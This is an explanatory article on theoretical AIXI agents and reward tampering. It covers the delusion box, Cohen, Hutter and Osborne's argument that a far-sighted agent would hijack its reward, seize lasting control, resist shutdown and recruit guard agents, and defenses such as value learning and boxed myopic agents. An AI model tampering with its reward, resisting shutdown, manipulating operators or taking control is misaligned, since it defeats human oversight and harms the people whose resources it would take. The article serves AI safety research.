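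AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but its evidence is one-sided because it never observes its own death. Suppose a risky environment has a harmless counterpart that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies its belief in the risky environment, relative to the harmless one, by the probability of surviving that step in the risky environment. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

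In the example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that the risky option is as dangerous as described and assigns 1% to the harmless twin, in which the same option is worth 0.5. It first chooses the safe option. If an operator makes it take the risky option and it survives six steps, which has a 1 in 64 chance, its belief in the danger falls to about 61%. It now values staying with the risky option at 0.22 and prefers it to the safe one, although the true value is still 0.045.

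An agent that avoids a danger is not falsely reassured in this way. If it never jumps off a cliff, both environments predict its percepts equally well, so it can keep believing that a jump would kill it.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that prefers to stop would shut itself down once it became capable enough, rather than improve itself further, and nobody would have to specify a tripwire in advance. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to stop is a serious design problem. The device works only if the agent's model treats being switched off as the end of all percepts. If the model predicts blank percepts that carry the usual penalties, the agent gains nothing by shutting down.

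### Utilities that depend on the environment

People often care about things they will never observe, such as what happens to a charitable gift. Suppose an agent sends one food parcel at each step, to either a northern or a southern island, and never hears back. In one candidate environment only the northern parcels arrive, and in the other only the southern ones do. A utility function over histories can reward the agent for sending parcels in a particular direction, but not for their arrival, because the same actions produce the same history in both environments.

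Mennen therefore defines the utility U on the program that generates the agent's world, together with the agent's actions. The formula for AIXI already sums over programs, so U can replace the sum of rewards inside it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest

Σ 2^(−|q|) · U(q, actions), summed over all programs q that fit the history

where the actions are those the policy would take in the world that q generates. If the agent gives the northern environment a probability of 0.7, sending every parcel north has an expected utility of 0.7 and sending every parcel south has 0.3.

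A best policy exists if U is bounded and, for each program, continuous in the actions. To prove this, Mennen takes a sequence of policies that converges to the agent's own policy and whose expected utilities approach the highest attainable level. By continuity, their utilities in each program converge to that of the agent's policy. Far enough along the sequence, the programs in which the utilities still differ noticeably have very little total weight, so they hardly affect the expected utility, because U is bounded. This condition differs from continuity over histories. Suppose a letter of thanks may come at any time, but only if the first parcel has arrived. In each program, the agent's first action determines whether the parcel arrives. But the history alone may never show whether it did, because the letter could always come at the next step.

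It is harder to guarantee that the agent learns. If only southern parcels arrive and no letters ever come, the agent sends everything north forever, expects a utility of 0.7 and achieves 0. Exploration cannot correct this, because no action produces evidence. Any policy sends the same parcels in both environments, so its utilities in the two add up to at most 1. It therefore falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible utility in one of them, and no agent can be asymptotically optimal for both. The convergence theorems still hold only if the agent's percepts eventually reveal what U depends on.

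The choice of programming language also matters more than it does for rewards. Suppose a 100-bit program and a 103-bit program produce exactly the same percepts for all actions, but parcels arrive in only one of them. The shorter program has eight times the weight, and no evidence can change this ratio. Another language might reverse which program is shorter. With rewards, the ratio would make no difference, because programs with the same percepts also give the same rewards.

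Nobody has a general method for writing down U. As Mennen describes it, computing U requires working out everything that happens in a given program and how desirable it is. But an arbitrary program does not come with labels for parcels or people. It may simulate islands atom by atom, or produce the same percepts by a shortcut that contains no islands. Even if someone solved this problem, most of the practical agents could not use the solution. The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW contain only probabilities of bits, and AIQI learns from rewards it has received without modeling the world explicitly, so neither has anything U could be applied to.

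## Agents that take control of their reward

An agent that maximizes reward does what its designers want only if it finds no better way to get reward. Suppose a robot washes plates and gets a reward of 0.6 per step, based on what a camera shows. It could instead spend five steps, without reward, taping a photograph of clean plates over the lens, and then get a reward of 1 at every step. If the robot plans 10 steps ahead, washing is worth 6 and the photograph is worth 5, so it washes. If it plans 20 steps ahead, washing is worth 12 and the photograph is worth 15, so it covers the lens. The robot that plans further ahead is a better approximation of a far-sighted AIXI, but it doesn't wash the plates. Giving the robot a richer class of models can have the same effect, because a robot whose models leave out the camera can't plan to cover it.

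Researchers call this wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centers. According to *Delusion box*, a page on LessWrong, before anyone gave the problem a formal model, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau supplied that model in 2011. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its percepts before it receives them. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs this program on the percept the world returns, and the agent receives the result. Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents, which differ in what they maximize and how they weigh the future.

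| Agent | What it maximizes | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The rewards in its percepts | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those percepts itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its history rules out | Does not use it consistently |

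The reward-seeking agent will use the box only once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r its average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p · r + (1 − p), so the agent switches to the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.6 without the box switches by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists, and one that averages 0.95 switches by about 95%. A higher r only delays the switch, because exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

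The goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing that the box exists. Each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If the real goal takes ten steps and three faked percepts would pass for it, the real goal is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and faking it is worth at least p · 2⁻³, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

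Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It seeks percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself. This argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to act similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, it would have no reason to do a useful task, such as washing dishes, if doing so taught it nothing.

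To benefit from the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their percepts of the world with ones they make themselves, so they can no longer see what is happening around them. The reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of its percepts alone, so it can still see threats coming. This is one reason it ends up acting like an agent whose only task is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

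Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, not theorems. The arguments don't depend on AIXI's choice of prior, so choosing a different universal Turing machine would not avoid the problem. Requiring a proof that a change increases expected reward, as a Gödel machine does, would not avoid it either, because using the box does increase the machine's expected reward.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

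Ring and Orseau's agent has already learned that it can alter its percepts. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to do so. Their article, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, starts by assuming the designers have a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent's computer as a reward.

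Two hypotheses then explain every reward the agent has received. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. If the proximal hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe, its weight stays at about a thousandth of the distal hypothesis's weight, however many rewards the agent receives.

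The agent can test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The designers wanted the agent to believe that hypothesis, but the proximal one correctly describes the equipment they built.

To get from here to a catastrophe, the argument needs six assumptions. Cohen restates and defends them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

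1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes working out what information is worth.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
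6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

In support of the first assumption, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what earns points. Whether the third assumption holds depends largely on the agent's task. "I win chess games" is a far shorter explanation of a chess program's rewards than one that involves the Earth, a computer and a memory cell, so a chess program might never give the longer explanation much weight. An agent that works in the physical world needs a model of cameras and computers anyway, and the proximal hypothesis adds only a few bits to that model.

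The second and fourth assumptions concern whether the test is worth making. Suppose the agent assigns the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.001 and expects a reward of 0.6 per step if it behaves. To run the test, it must give up one step's reward. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can raise its reward to 1 per step, so with N steps left the expected gain from the test is about 0.001 · 0.4 · N, which exceeds 0.6 when N is above 1,500. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards would not run the test, but for an agent that plans for a million steps, the expected gain is hundreds of times the reward it gives up.

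Designers could try to rule out the proximal hypothesis during training by holding up misleading papers themselves and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. Cohen discusses this in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can amend the hypothesis to "the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data but is longer. If the amendment takes 5 extra bits, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of 32, and the test is worth running only for an agent with more than 48,000 steps left. Cohen considers it worth studying whether designers could lengthen the hypothesis enough to make an agent ignore it altogether.

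### Why the agent would want lasting control

A robot that covers its lens can expect its owner to take the photograph down. Rewriting the memory cell that stores the reward has the same weakness, because the agent would get the maximum reward but someone might then switch it off. Cohen concludes that an agent with a long horizon would wait to act until it could stop people from interfering. It would then keep using energy to make its reward more secure, for instance by building a defense against comets, even if this raised its chance of permanent reward only from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. People need some of that energy to grow food, and the sixth assumption implies that they would lose a competition for it.

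The last step depends on the program maximizing its reward exactly. A program that accepts a loss of 0.01 has no reason to pursue a gain of less than a millionth. But it would still act to prevent a shutdown that it considered 5% likely and that would eliminate most of its future reward. Tolerating small losses therefore removes the comet defense but not the conflict with the program's owner.

Using other advanced agents as guards may not help. If the guards also maximize reward, the guarded agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

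Cohen's argument depends heavily on the fifth and sixth assumptions, and the mathematics of AIXI supports neither. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the more general thesis that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. He argues that no leading defense of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Cohen's argument assumes less than the general thesis because it derives the motive to gain power for only one kind of learner. It still requires that the agent be capable of taking over, and it doesn't predict when such agents will exist.

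Cohen thinks the second, third and fourth assumptions are the most likely to fail. Even so, in personal estimates that deliberately lean towards optimism, Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously capable agent built without regard to the argument would happen to violate at least one assumption. Cohen instead expects safety to come from designs that violate an assumption on purpose, such as the pessimistic agent described earlier, which violates the second.

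### Attaching utility to a model of the world

The plate-washing robot covers its lens because its reward depends on what the camera shows. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes to make utility depend on the agent's model of the world instead. The agent first finds the most probable model q of its history, where a model is a program with random steps and internal states. It then calculates

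u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over all sequences z of internal states

Here u(h, z) is the utility of the history if the model's internal states were z. For the robot, these states would include whether the plates are clean. Suppose clean plates are worth 1 and dirty ones 0. The camera now shows clean plates, but the history also records that the robot taped a photograph over the lens. A good model might give the plates a 5% chance of being clean, so the utility is 0.05. Covering the lens has gained the robot nothing and made it harder for the robot to see what it is doing.

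The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model of the environment. They can do this for chess because they know the environment completely, but they can't for an environment they know nothing about. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests that they supply descriptions, images or recordings of the things they care about. The agent would then match these to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching.

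A false match could be worse. If the designers specify a clean plate with a set of images, the robot's model may contain both a plate and a photograph of a plate, and the photograph may fit the images better. The problem of two explanations of reward then recurs, because two structures fit the same specification. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself while drying its hair. This is a fair answer for bad models, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts every percept correctly when the specification is still matched to the wrong structure in it. Hibbard also supports the proposal with only two worked examples and gives no proof for agents in general.

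### Learning the utility function

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent should learn its utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes this agent as assuming that a true utility function exists, treating its observations as evidence about that function, and trying to bring about states that the function rates highly. The designers don't have to write the function down, but they do have to specify how each possible observation bears on each candidate utility function.

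The weak point is that the agent can influence its own evidence. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that is unsure which of two utility functions is the true one:

| Utility function | Agent's belief | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to always report 1. Only u₂ gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the program becomes certain that u₂ is true and expects a utility of 1. Staying in the neutral position is worth 0, so it prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that if the evidence is a reward signal, an unrestricted agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. Agents that learn from people's behavior or advice can tamper with their evidence in the same way.

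In Everitt and Hutter's solution, value reinforcement learning with a consistency rule, the agent may take an action only if two probabilities, B(r | s) and C(r | s), are equal for every reward r in every state s the action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe r in s, taking into account any tampering with the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s, according to the agent's beliefs about utility functions.

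In the example, losing with the sensor fixed at 1 gives B(1) = 1 but C(1) = 1/3, so the rule forbids it. The rule allows losing with a working sensor, because B and C both assign probability 1/3 to a reward of 1 and 2/3 to a reward of −1. The expected reward is then 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · (−1) = −1/3, so the program stays in the neutral position.

For every permitted action a, the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all states s and utility functions u

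The observed reward no longer appears in this formula. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but before it acts, the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. It therefore can't choose an action in order to shift its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Similarly, opening a fridge can reveal whether there is milk inside, but deciding to open it should not make milk more likely.

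Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a model with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of every reward, always report the worst value or always report the best. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor reported the best value. The restricted agent formed its beliefs about ten utility functions from two states where its designers knew the sensor worked. Under most settings, the rule then permitted only states with a working sensor.

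The theorem removes the motive for tampering, but some tampering can still pass the rule. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, because both utility functions predict 0 there. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass too, and a program that lost would learn the opposite of the truth. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors don't go wrong unless the agent has a reason to interfere with them.

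The result also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The rule requires exact agreement in every state with nonzero probability, which suits a small model better than AIXI. An agent that considers every computable environment possible might give every action a tiny chance of leading to a faulty sensor, and the rule would then permit no action. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough.

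The rule may not even stop the experiment with the sheet of paper. Suppose the agent thinks utility is equally likely to be the number on the magic box or the number the camera sees, and is just as unsure which of the two it will receive as a reward. With the paper in place, B and C each give both numbers a probability of 1/2. Because they agree, the rule lets the agent go ahead, and the reward of 1 will convince it that only the camera matters. To prevent this, the designers would have to exclude the number the camera sees from the agent's hypotheses about utility. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how to choose a suitable class of utility functions. Having to choose one brings back part of the specification problem that value learning was meant to avoid.

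### Confining the agent's concern to short episodes

Another approach keeps the reward signal but limits how many steps ahead the agent counts reward. In the plate-washing example, covering the lens yields more reward than washing only if the robot counts at least 13 steps. Over 12 steps, washing yields 7.2 and covering the lens with the photograph yields 7. The safe limit depends on the quickest form of tampering, however. If the robot could cover the lens in one step, doing so would yield more than washing over as few as three steps.

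Cohen's version, Boxed Myopic AI, adds physical isolation. An operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, asks it questions, reads its answers on a screen and enters rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. Tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal. The agent may try to flatter or manipulate the operator for a higher reward, but it gains nothing from a plan that takes effect outside after the episode ends. The design is meant to violate the fifth assumption, because a theoretical argument could then rule out the agent's influence on the outside world during the episode.

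An agent with short episodes can still learn from every earlier episode while maximizing reward only in the current one, because the length of its memory and the length of its horizon are separate choices. Convergence theorems that require a bounded horizon hold even when that horizon is short.

The proposal assumes that engineers can build the room and that the agent can't extend the episode. As Cohen notes, an agent with a horizon of one hour might work out how to stop the clock in an hour and a half, so the designers should ask how long it would take to break the timer, which may be much less time than it would take to take over the world. The design also limits the agent's usefulness to what one person can understand and carry out of the room. Many developers will want agents that pursue long projects in the world, and Cohen does not expect them to adopt this restriction by accident.

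### Do trained systems approach AIXI?

All of this concerns idealized agents. In 2026, AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization, announced a research program based on its founders' belief that reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead and keep learning while they work will come closer to some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The founders concede that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. They don't know what path the convergence would take or how close it would come. Their open questions include how an agent should reason about itself as it improves and how limits on computation affect its preference for simple explanations.

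A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of long-horizon agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that AI systems trained by popular methods will follow such a sequence as they grow more capable. AIXI's formalism treats reward as the quantity to maximize, while developers in practice use it to signal the behavior they want. On this view, the agents in Cohen's argument unsurprisingly disregard what their designers meant, because the problem they solve doesn't require the reward to convey anything.

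The commenter added that developers have good reason to keep their present methods, which train a model on large amounts of existing data and then apply reinforcement learning in episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. People can judge a short episode more easily than a long one, and the initial training may make it easier to predict how the model will generalize. Developers would extend the horizon only if the signal continued to work. The commenter therefore thought that theorists should study assistance games, in which a person knows the goal and the agent has to infer it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extend their argument to these games, but the commenter objected that the extension combines an extremely capable learner with a very crude form of communication. People learn what others want even though they know that all their evidence comes through their eyes and ears.

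The founders' replies in the discussion address related questions but don't directly rebut this objection. One reply calls large language models the best known approximation of AIXI and says the lab aims to develop a theory of what they do. Another says the lab won't advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. The announcement offers a more modest defense, attributed to one founder, Cole Wyeth, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. It also argues that textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps, so it can't address an agent that might ruin its own instruction. These arguments justify studying AIXI even if trained systems never converge to it, but they don't make convergence more likely.

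The interviewers also raise an objection from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The objection is that training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward but need not produce an agent that wants reward, just as evolution did not produce people who want as many descendants as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and tries out behavior only in the real world, whereas a training program can also test a policy in imagined situations. His main reply returns to the example of a series of unfamiliar video games. An agent that must learn what counts as success while playing has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward.

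This reply is convincing for agents that have to learn their goals while operating. It is weaker for a system that acquired its goals in training and now learns only how to achieve them, since it can use the score to learn which moves work without valuing the score itself. The theorems about AIQI and Self-AIXI don't settle which kind of system training produces, because they assume an agent that keeps maximizing reward for as long as it runs. Examples of trained models exploiting a faulty reward wouldn't settle it alone either, because both sides would expect a model to exploit a broken test again if training had repeatedly rewarded it for passing that test. Cohen's argument makes the stronger prediction that a capable agent in a new setting would run an experiment to find out whether its reward depends on the task or only on the number it receives.
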